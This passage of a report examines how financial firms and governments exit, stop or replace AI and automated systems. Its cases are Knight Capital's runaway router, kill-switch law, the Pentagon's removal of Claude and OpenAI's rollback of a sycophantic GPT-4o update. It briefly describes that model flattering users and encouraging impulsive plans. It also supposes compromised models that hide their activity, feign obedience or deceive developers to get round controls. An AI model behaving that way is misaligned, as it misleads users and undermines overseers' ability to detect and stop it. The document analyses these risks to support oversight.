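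Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, however, and Google develops its own leading models. DORA applies the criteria to the services of a whole corporate group, so a bank that uses Google's models through Google Cloud may already benefit somewhat from oversight that a customer dealing directly with OpenAI lacks.

Overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. They must also assess how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, which could make exits more practical. It is less clear how much influence they will have over American companies. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited.

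Designation might itself cause an exit. A critical supplier based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of being designated, or financial firms may not use its services. An AI developer is unlikely to refuse, given the interest that Andries described, but a refusal would be a useful scenario for a drill because all the developer's European banking customers would have to find another model at once.

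### Can banks really leave a dominant supplier?

Critics suspect that many exit plans are compliance paperwork. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports the view of Copla, a compliance vendor, that a firm may have the right to end a contract and still be unable to manage without the service. Copla has a commercial interest in finding firms' plans inadequate, but DORA partly supports its argument. Article 28 requires firms to be able to leave any critical supplier without disruption, while Article 31 lists a "lack of real alternatives" among the reasons for designating a supplier as critical. It is hard to see how a bank could fully comply with Article 28 if its supplier has no real alternatives.

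The market for AI has much the same problem. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". A longer analysis in the same issue, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), finds that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Sharing the underlying technology can expose them to the same risks even when they use it for different tasks.

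A plan that works for one bank may therefore fail when many banks need it together. Suppose one developer does a share $s$ of all banks' AI work, and its competitors could each take on extra work equal to a fraction $k$ of what they do now. If the developer's model becomes unusable, the competitors can absorb only

$$\frac{k(1-s)}{s}$$

of the displaced work. If $s$ is 60% and $k$ is 20%, that is about 13%. Every bank may have named a competent alternative in its exit plan, and most would still be turned away. Developers could probably add capacity or put banks ahead of other customers, though hospitals and power companies might be asking for the same favour.

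Supporters of exit planning can argue that most trouble with suppliers doesn't require an overnight exit. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual report on incidents under DORA. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, and that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major incidents. A bank that has copies of its data and a second supplier under contract will cope better with ordinary failures, even if it could never leave its main supplier overnight. The ECB evidently thinks some preparation is practical, since it advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE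 alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

On balance, a single bank can realistically plan to leave a single model, provided it has kept its own evaluation cases and has run some of the work elsewhere. Leaving a cloud company that also holds the bank's data is much harder. No bank can tell from its own plan whether its alternative supplier would have enough capacity for all the banks that would switch to it. Supervisors could find out by asking each bank which supplier it would turn to, adding up the work involved and asking those suppliers how much of it they could take.

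## Legal duties to have an off switch

DORA covers leaving a supplier in an orderly way, while other laws require firms to be able to stop an automated system immediately. Some of the most detailed of these laws apply to securities trading, where a faulty program can lose a large amount of money before anyone finds the fault.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order router sent out millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it had traded by mistake. These details come from the US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

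The router, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and nobody checked the work. Flagged orders ran the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth they ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have.

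| Time (Eastern) | What the router did | What staff could see |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | Processed flagged orders for trading before the market opened | The first of 97 automatic emails naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | Began sending endless small orders from the eighth server | A large position growing in an account that mixed trades from several sources |
| Before about 10:15 | Began doing the same on the other seven servers, after engineers removed the new code from them | Delayed and inaccurate position reports |
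| About 10:15 | Stopped | $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that Knight had sold without owning |

Senior staff knew from the opening bell that something was wrong but couldn't tell where it came from. The growing position was in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order, along with other positions. The monitoring screen sent no alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. At that morning's average pace of about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. The limit was not connected to the router, so the orders kept going out. The router had no automatic shutdown, although one of Knight's trading groups had one for some of its strategies.

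The engineers would have known where to look if they had read the emails. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

The engineers instead removed the newest code, a sensible first step when a system fails on the day of an update. The fault was in the old code, Power Peg, which was still on the seven servers that had been working correctly. Without the new code, flagged orders activated it on those servers too.

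Knight could have stopped all eight servers without knowing the cause, by disconnecting its SMARS router from the market. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to do this, and Knight had not given them any. Disconnecting would have done some harm, because the router carried at least about 1% of trading in US-listed shares and customers would have had to send their orders elsewhere. But Knight's eventual loss was about $10 million for every minute the router ran. An operator can similarly revoke a misbehaving AI agent's credentials before finding out whether the fault is in the agent's model, memory or tools.

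Knight had also had a drill go wrong. In October 2011 it held a weekend disaster recovery test using invented market data. One trading desk was still using that data to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added a check of the test data to its list of recovery steps, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Any drill that removes an AI system needs a similar check at the end, because the fallback system may still have test data or temporary permissions that staff gave it for the drill.

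### What the trading rules require

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already addressed this danger. It requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach an exchange. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule.

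Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS, the router, malfunctioned. This kind of review can't find missing controls. If Knight had asked its engineers to stop the router on a test system at an arbitrary moment, it would probably have learned within minutes that nobody knew when they were allowed to do so.

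EU law is more explicit about the off switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knight's staff lacked that kind of information when they looked at the 33 Account. Compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to the switch or be able to reach someone who controls it.

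*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that a firm with several trading systems can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single switch, provided a single decision can withdraw all its orders immediately. It also mentions gradual procedures to limit disorder in the market, because prices may jump if a large firm suddenly withdraws all its orders.

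Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight. Its orders had already led to four million completed trades, which kill functionality doesn't reverse, and the router would have kept sending new orders. Article 5 of the regulation addresses the new orders by requiring firms to develop and test their algorithms so that the firms can switch them off when market conditions require it. The firm still has to deal with the completed trades itself, in its own version of a look-back review.

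### Does anyone have to press the switch?

Under the EU regulation, firms assess their trading systems every year and write a validation report. Senior management approves the report, and internal auditors, if the firm has any, check it. As part of this assessment, Article 10 requires firms to stress test the systems and the controls in Articles 12 to 18, including the kill functionality. Firms run the test with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

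So the switch has to work under heavy load. But firms must run these tests without affecting live trading, and the regulation does not require whoever would be on duty in an emergency to take part. Engineers could run the whole test at night on a copy of the system. This would help them find a switch that fails under load, but it would not show whether the duty manager knows the switch exists or reveal connections that the copy lacks.

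More recent guidance goes only slightly further. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider testing again, including changes to the kill switch's logic and the retraining of machine-learning components. The briefing is not binding and draws on a 2024 review, which found that most firms had controls to check orders before sending them, but that their practices differed and were not always robust.

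The briefing is firmer on bought-in algorithms, stating that firms should be able to suspend or terminate outsourced trading "without dependence on the third-party provider's consent or intervention". Every operator that rents an AI model should want this in its contract. If a bank has to ask its supplier to switch off an agent, the supplier's response time adds to the length of the bank's disruption.

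### California's shutdown bill and its successor

Trading firms are responsible for stopping their own systems. California's legislature tried to put a similar duty on the developers of the largest AI models. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown.

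The bill's definition of a full shutdown left out copies beyond the developer's control, so copies made from published or stolen model parameters would have kept running.

SB 1047 would also have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This was sensible, but the developer was the wrong party to judge that risk alone. A developer may know that a hospital group is a customer without knowing whether the hospitals use the model to draft letters or to sort emergency patients. The hospitals know this, and how long their staff could manage without the model. A workable version of the bill would have had customers report which important services depended on the model and how much notice they needed before a shutdown.

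Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The objection has some merit for critical infrastructure, where switching off a small model that controls a substation may be more dangerous than switching off a huge one that answers homework questions.

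A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not require a shutdown capability and leaves developers to decide whether and how to stop a misaligned model. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

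American banks have even less specific guidance. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026) reports that on 17 April 2026 three federal banking regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models. The new guidance, which isn't binding, replaces a 2011 standard and excludes generative AI and AI agents because the technology is new and changing fast. Regulators still expect banks to manage these systems under their own risk policies, so each bank has to decide whether it needs an off switch and how to test it.

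### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or a similar procedure to halt them in a safe state.

The last condition, that the system stop in a safe state, is the hardest to meet. A system that recommends whether to grant a loan is in a safe state as soon as it stops, because the application waits. A grid battery's controller may not reach a safe state unless another controller takes over. Only the operator can supply the fallback that makes stopping safe, even if the provider builds the stop button.

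Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a serious risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. The deployer must also assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties come close to the guidance that Knight's engineers lacked, but the Act does not require anyone to practise a suspension.

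Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until they have informed the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the causes. They will therefore have both a legal and a practical reason to take snapshots and preserve logs first.

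The Act covers only some critical systems. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, systems that triage emergency patients, and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The credit category excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank's loan agent would need a stop button, but the fraud agent that screens every payment might not. DORA's general duties still apply to the fraud agent. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

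These duties also do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

### Do 72% of banks lack a kill switch?

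One statistic in Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) suggests that few American banks could stop a faulty model. The index is based on an April 2026 survey of 230 people working at US banks. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and advice to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

Survey respondents chose one of four answers to the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" About 79 people (34.35%) chose kill-switch protocols, and 37.83% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The rest chose helping affected customers or preparing for hostile attacks. The 72% is the sum of the first two percentages.

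The question asked respondents to name their bank's weakest area, so the answers can't be used to count how many banks have a kill switch. Someone might have named an excellent switch because everything else at the bank was even better, or named regulatory reporting when the bank had no switch. The respondents were also individuals, and some may have worked for the same bank.

The press release and news coverage overstated this result. Respondents had named the areas where they were "least prepared", but Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) said they had reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The trade newspaper American Banker then ran the story under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). Duffus and May, who both work for Wolters Kluwer, report the result more accurately, as the share of respondents who named either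 area.

The survey does support the weaker claim that about a third of these bankers, given four parts of incident response to choose from, thought their bank was worst at stopping a model. That is still worrying, because every other step in removing a model has to wait until it is stopped. A better survey would ask each bank when it last switched off a model that customers depended on, who gave the order and how long it took.

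### A switch that is dangerous to use

Duffus and May argue that if managers won't disable a failing system because important work would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". They recommend that a bank have a tested fallback, give a named person the authority to act, and agree in advance on the conditions for acting.

Their argument is easier to judge with a simple model. Let $p$ be the probability, in a manager's view, that the AI system is seriously faulty. Let $H$ be the further harm it will do if it is faulty and keeps running, and $C$ the harm caused by stopping it. Stopping is the better choice when $pH$ is greater than $C$, or

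$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $H$ is $40 million. If the bank has no fallback and stopping the system would cost $30 million, the manager should wait until the probability of a fault passes 75%. If the system is compromised and hides what it is doing, the evidence may never get that strong. If a practised fallback reduces the cost to $4 million, the manager should stop the system once the probability passes 10%.

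So managers will delay using a switch that is dangerous to use, and the delay may be reasonable. This is a stronger argument for rehearsal than the idea that managers are timid. A drill can lower $C$ by exposing problems with the fallback while they are still easy to fix. It also gives the manager an estimate of $C$. Without that estimate, a manager may well assume the worst, particularly since people will blame the manager for the disruption but may never hear about the harm that stopping the system prevented.

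Knight is only partial evidence for this argument. Its staff had no instructions about when to disconnect the router, and they tried to repair it instead. A drill would have helped them because they lacked those instructions, but the SEC does not report that anyone refused to disconnect the router because it would be too disruptive.

Rehearsal has its own costs. Knight lost $7.5 million in a botched recovery test, about 1.6% of what it lost the following August. On those figures, even a drill that went that badly would have been worth holding if it had cut the chance of the August disaster by more than 1.6 percentage points. Most drills should cost far less, though a hospital can't so easily put a price on harm to patients.

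Making a shutdown cheaper also brings more false alarms. A manager who acts on a 10% suspicion will be wrong nine times out of ten, and each mistake still costs $4 million in the example. If the bank punishes the first false alarm, the next manager will wait for more certainty and the benefit of the drill will disappear. The bank has to accept these mistakes when it sets the conditions for a shutdown, and it should tell the people who hold the switch that it accepts them.

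A drill might also show that the fallback doesn't work and that stopping the system would be disastrous. Managers would then be more reluctant to use the switch, but they would have learned, while the AI was working properly, that they had to build a better fallback or give the AI less of the work.

Automatic limits avoid the problem of reluctance because nobody has to make a decision. If Knight had connected a $100 million limit to its router, fifty times the one on the 33 Account, the orders would have stopped after about 40 seconds at the average pace. Such limits work well for faults that show up in a number that someone measures. But a compromised payment agent could send money to the wrong people while keeping every payment and daily total within its limits, so a person has to be ready to stop it.

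Regulators could require firms to practise shutdowns on part of the live system. Under Article 12, a trading firm must already be able to cancel any subset of its orders, so it could withdraw one algorithm's orders from one exchange during a quiet hour, without telling the desk the time in advance. The ban on affecting live trading applies to the yearly stress tests, and a small exercise like this could be held separately from them.

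## Removing Claude from the Pentagon in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop using products from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to move to other suppliers. The Pentagon had not rehearsed the move, which took a little over seven months.

The cause of the removal was a dispute over limits on use, not a safety fault. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes", Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon argued that a supplier that restricted lawful uses was inserting itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions covered broad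 areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. Court rulings in August and September conflicted. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### From the order to the announcement

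Officials knew beforehand that they could not simply switch Claude off. In mid-February, one told reporters that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement" if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

Hegseth's order barred military contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic "effective immediately", as Michigan Public reported in *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). But it gave Anthropic six months to hand its own services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

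Some contractors acted within days. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that an investor in defence start-ups said ten of his firm's companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Meanwhile, the military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026).

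Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, and in May the Pentagon signed further classified contracts with AI companies. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The Pentagon missed its target of removing Claude completely by the end of August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Pentagon and Anthropic in Conflict, Claude Removed*, by the South Korean journalist Jeong (2026), summarises the BBC's report and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

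It is unclear when Claude left the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for combining and analysing intelligence. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven the week before the October announcement. Both statements could be true if most users had switched but the old model was still installed and available. That would matter little in a contract dispute, but if an attacker controlled the model, an unused copy that could still read classified data would be as dangerous as one in regular use.

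### Where Claude sat

Claude reached classified users through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and a platform made by Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and businesses, according to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. Palantir also runs Maven, where Claude sorted and analysed information. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic was the first company to put its models on the classified cloud. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there.

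The military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and had it summarise large amounts of material for people to read. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

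This made the removal easier in one respect, because no other controller had to take over within seconds, as one would with a grid battery. Analysts could still read the original documents, though not necessarily fast enough.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, whereas one person with AI can do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If the two weeks contained ten eight-hour days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, a thousand times as much. Sankar's company sells the system, and his figures cover all the AI involved, not just Claude. Even if he exaggerated tenfold, the old method would still take a hundred times as much work, so the military could not have kept up the same pace by adding a few planners.

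### Minutes to swap, months to approve

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine reports that the swap itself takes minutes. As with a bank's fraud agent, an engineer mainly has to redirect requests to the new model.

Replacing Claude is slow. A new model has to pass security reviews before anyone may use it on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Engineers also have to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and staff have to rewrite the prompts and routines they built around it.

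An example with invented numbers shows how little the speed of the swap matters. Suppose an organisation uses a model in 40 systems, each system needs a three-week review before it can use another model, and the reviewers can handle five systems at a time. The reviews then take

$$\frac{40}{5}\times 3 = 24 \text{ weeks},$$

while 40 swaps of ten minutes each take less than seven hours altogether. An instant swap would save those seven hours. Doubling the number of reviewers would save 12 weeks, and so would approving a second model for half the systems in advance. The last option is the only one that helps in an emergency, because new reviewers are no use on the first night.

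Staff also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes, as a bank's analysts would with a new fraud agent. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worried that this risk would rise slightly in the early stages. She did not measure the effect, but a cautious operator could record the new model's errors for the first few weeks and share the list with staff.

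Some staff delayed the move away from Claude. Those who had built the most elaborate routines around it had the most to lose, and were probably also best able to test a replacement. An organisation could recruit them as testers early, before they look for ways to keep the old system.

Staff may also keep using a model at home after an order to stop using it at work. An unnamed official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Claude's replacements, but it shows why staff might turn to a private account. If the model were compromised, the organisation would have to tell them to stop using it there too.

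The same dispute can also arise with the new supplier. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff, according to Scientific American. A buyer that removes a model because of a contract term should find out whether the next supplier is likely to want the same term.

### Forecasts and results

Forecasts of how long replacing Claude would take ranged from three to eighteen months. The actual time was 220 days from the order to the BBC's report, in the lower half of that range. Officials' estimates were mostly a little too short. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the most useful early estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

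| Date in 2026 | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | Six months to hand over to another supplier | A little over seven months |
| 17 March | Stanley | More than a month before the move could start in the Iran operations | Tests of rival models were still under way in June |
| 10 September | Michael | Complete by the end of September | The BBC reported the end of use on 5 October |

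By Stanley's estimate, at least 49 of the first 181 days would pass before the military began to move its Iran work, using up more than a quarter of the time Hegseth had allowed.

The last part of the migration went more smoothly than it often does in large software projects. If 90% of the work had moved after 195 days, a steady pace would have finished the job on day 217, and it was finished by day 220. But Michael did not explain what the 90% measured. If he meant 90% of users, the remaining work could have included most of the systems that were difficult to move.

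Other organisations should treat seven months as a fairly good result. The president had ordered the change, the Pentagon could spend heavily on it, and several developers wanted the contracts. A hospital group would have less money and less influence over suppliers, but it would not have to get its new model through classified security reviews.

### How well the replacements worked

Officials and Palantir say the replacements work well. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models without any operational impact.

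This is weak evidence. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar told the same interviewer that customers' ability to switch models had been driving Palantir's commercial growth. Users' preferences are also a poor guide to accuracy, since readers may like a quick, fluent summary that leaves out an important report. And if the military stopped updating Claude after the order, users were comparing a new model with an old one.

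The Pentagon could have collected better evidence, because Claude was still available while the Pentagon tested the alternatives. It could have given Claude and each rival the same intelligence reports to summarize, then had analysts count the errors without knowing which model wrote which summary. Neither Michael nor Sankar cited such a comparison.

The clearest improvement is that the military no longer depends on one developer. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because any developer might fall behind its competitors. According to Stan, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If one fails, users may be able to move to another that has already passed its reviews. They would still depend on Palantir's platform and the same shared documents.

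### OpenAI's four-day rollback

In this case the customer, the Pentagon, removed the model. A developer can remove its own model much faster, because it controls the servers and may have an earlier version ready.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, at greater length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

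It released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday staff had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

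The episode lasted about four days from the end of the release. The rollback took one day, and detection took at least twice as long, even though the fault was visible in ordinary conversations and users were complaining about it publicly. A model that misbehaved only when a hidden trigger appeared could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI also had some warning before the release, when several of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tested for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

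The users liked the model partly because of its fault. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a trial that measured whether they liked the model was a poor way to find this problem. The Pentagon could miss the same kind of problem if it judged its new models mainly by what Maven users prefer.

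Afterwards OpenAI said it would block releases over behavioural problems, even when the metrics looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates early. It had at first assumed that this update was too small to need much explanation, but it promised to announce even subtle changes in future. Such announcements help anyone who builds a service on someone else's model, because staff who know when the model changed can recognise the change as a likely cause of problems that appear soon after.

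OpenAI's two remedies would be less reliable against worse faults. Changing the system prompt depends on the model following its instructions, and a misaligned model might only pretend to follow them. The rollback worked because the update had caused the problem and the previous version was sound. Neither remedy addressed the effects of advice that people had already taken.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

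Customers can lose access to a model within hours. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both for every customer that night. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order using its powers over exports. Customers had less than seven hours' notice, and most probably had none.

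The government had not explained its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow, that it had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

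The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore had to cut off everyone. Similarly, if a hospital's emergency department and billing office use an AI system through the same account, the hospital cannot suspend the system for billing without also cutting off the emergency department. Separate credentials for each use would let the hospital remove the system in stages.

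The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so some of the people best placed to investigate the alleged weakness may have lost access to the model.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could have switched models without changing suppliers. A customer who has lost confidence in the supplier would not want to do this, but here the older models would have been a reasonable choice for many tasks.

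Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and had let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again the week before. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned on 1 July.

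On 12 June nobody could have told customers how long they would have to wait. A business that moved everything to another developer might have seen Fable 5 return the next morning, while one that waited might have waited for ever. Computer scientists know this choice as the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy without knowing how many days the snow will last. Let $d$ be the daily cost of managing without the model, $M$ the cost of moving permanently to another, and $T$ the unknown length of the outage. If the customer waits until the accumulated cost of waiting equals $M$ and then moves, the total cost is never more than

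$$2\min(dT,\,M),$$

which is twice what a customer with perfect foresight would have paid. This ignores the time the move itself takes.

Suppose that waiting costs $50,000 a day and moving costs $500,000. The customer should wait ten days, then move if the outage hasn't ended. In a 19-day outage, this costs $1 million, twice the cost of moving immediately. In a five-day outage, it costs $250,000, which is the least possible. The rule makes sense when the outage might end with the customer using the model again, but not when the customer no longer trusts the model, because then there is no point in waiting for it to come back.

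The government's February order gave the military six months to stop using the model, while its June order, which mainly affected private customers, allowed only a few hours. The orders also had different grounds, a contract dispute in February and an alleged security weakness in June. Even so, a company should not assume that the authorities will give it as much time as they gave themselves.

The Pentagon's open-weight models offer some protection from a sudden withdrawal. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so the Pentagon can run a copy on its own computers that Nvidia cannot switch off. But if someone discovers a serious fault in the model, the Pentagon has to find every copy and switch it off itself.

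### If Claude had had to go overnight

The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so the military never had to find out how long it could manage without a model.

Stanley's estimate suggests that if the military had cut off Claude on 27 February, staff in the Iran operations might have worked without an approved language model for at least seven weeks during a war. Commanders could have shortened this gap by waiving security reviews. But if the military had removed Claude because an attacker had altered it, a hurried review of its replacement would have been a serious risk.

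Unlike most emergency drills, the removal involved the real system, lasted as long as a real replacement, and ended with other models doing the work. It therefore gives good evidence that approvals, connections and staff habits take up most of the time in replacing a system, but almost none about how quickly the Pentagon could detect a bad model, decide to stop it, or fall back on people.

Nothing worked against the removal. Anthropic fought the designation in court, but Amodei had offered to help with a "smooth transition" and said that troops should not lose important tools during major combat operations. Engineers had no reason to search for hidden copies of Claude or to distrust its logs.

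Most importantly, the Pentagon could still trust what Claude had already written. Anthropic's models had been on classified networks since late 2024. If an attacker had altered one of them, analysts would have had to recheck up to 14 months of summaries, along with any reports and decisions that relied on them. The analysts best able to do this would also have been filling in for the missing model.

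## Exercises in responding to AI incidents

The military kept using Claude for months while it prepared the replacements. Since 2024, governments, think tanks and industry groups have rehearsed AI emergencies that would leave much less time, such as an attack on an AI system or a model that may have escaped its developer's control. These rehearsals were discussions, and those whose length was published lasted half a day or less. Nobody had to switch off a real AI system, run a service without one or put a replacement into use, although firms in one series were asked how much of their service they could keep going.

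### An attack on an AI system

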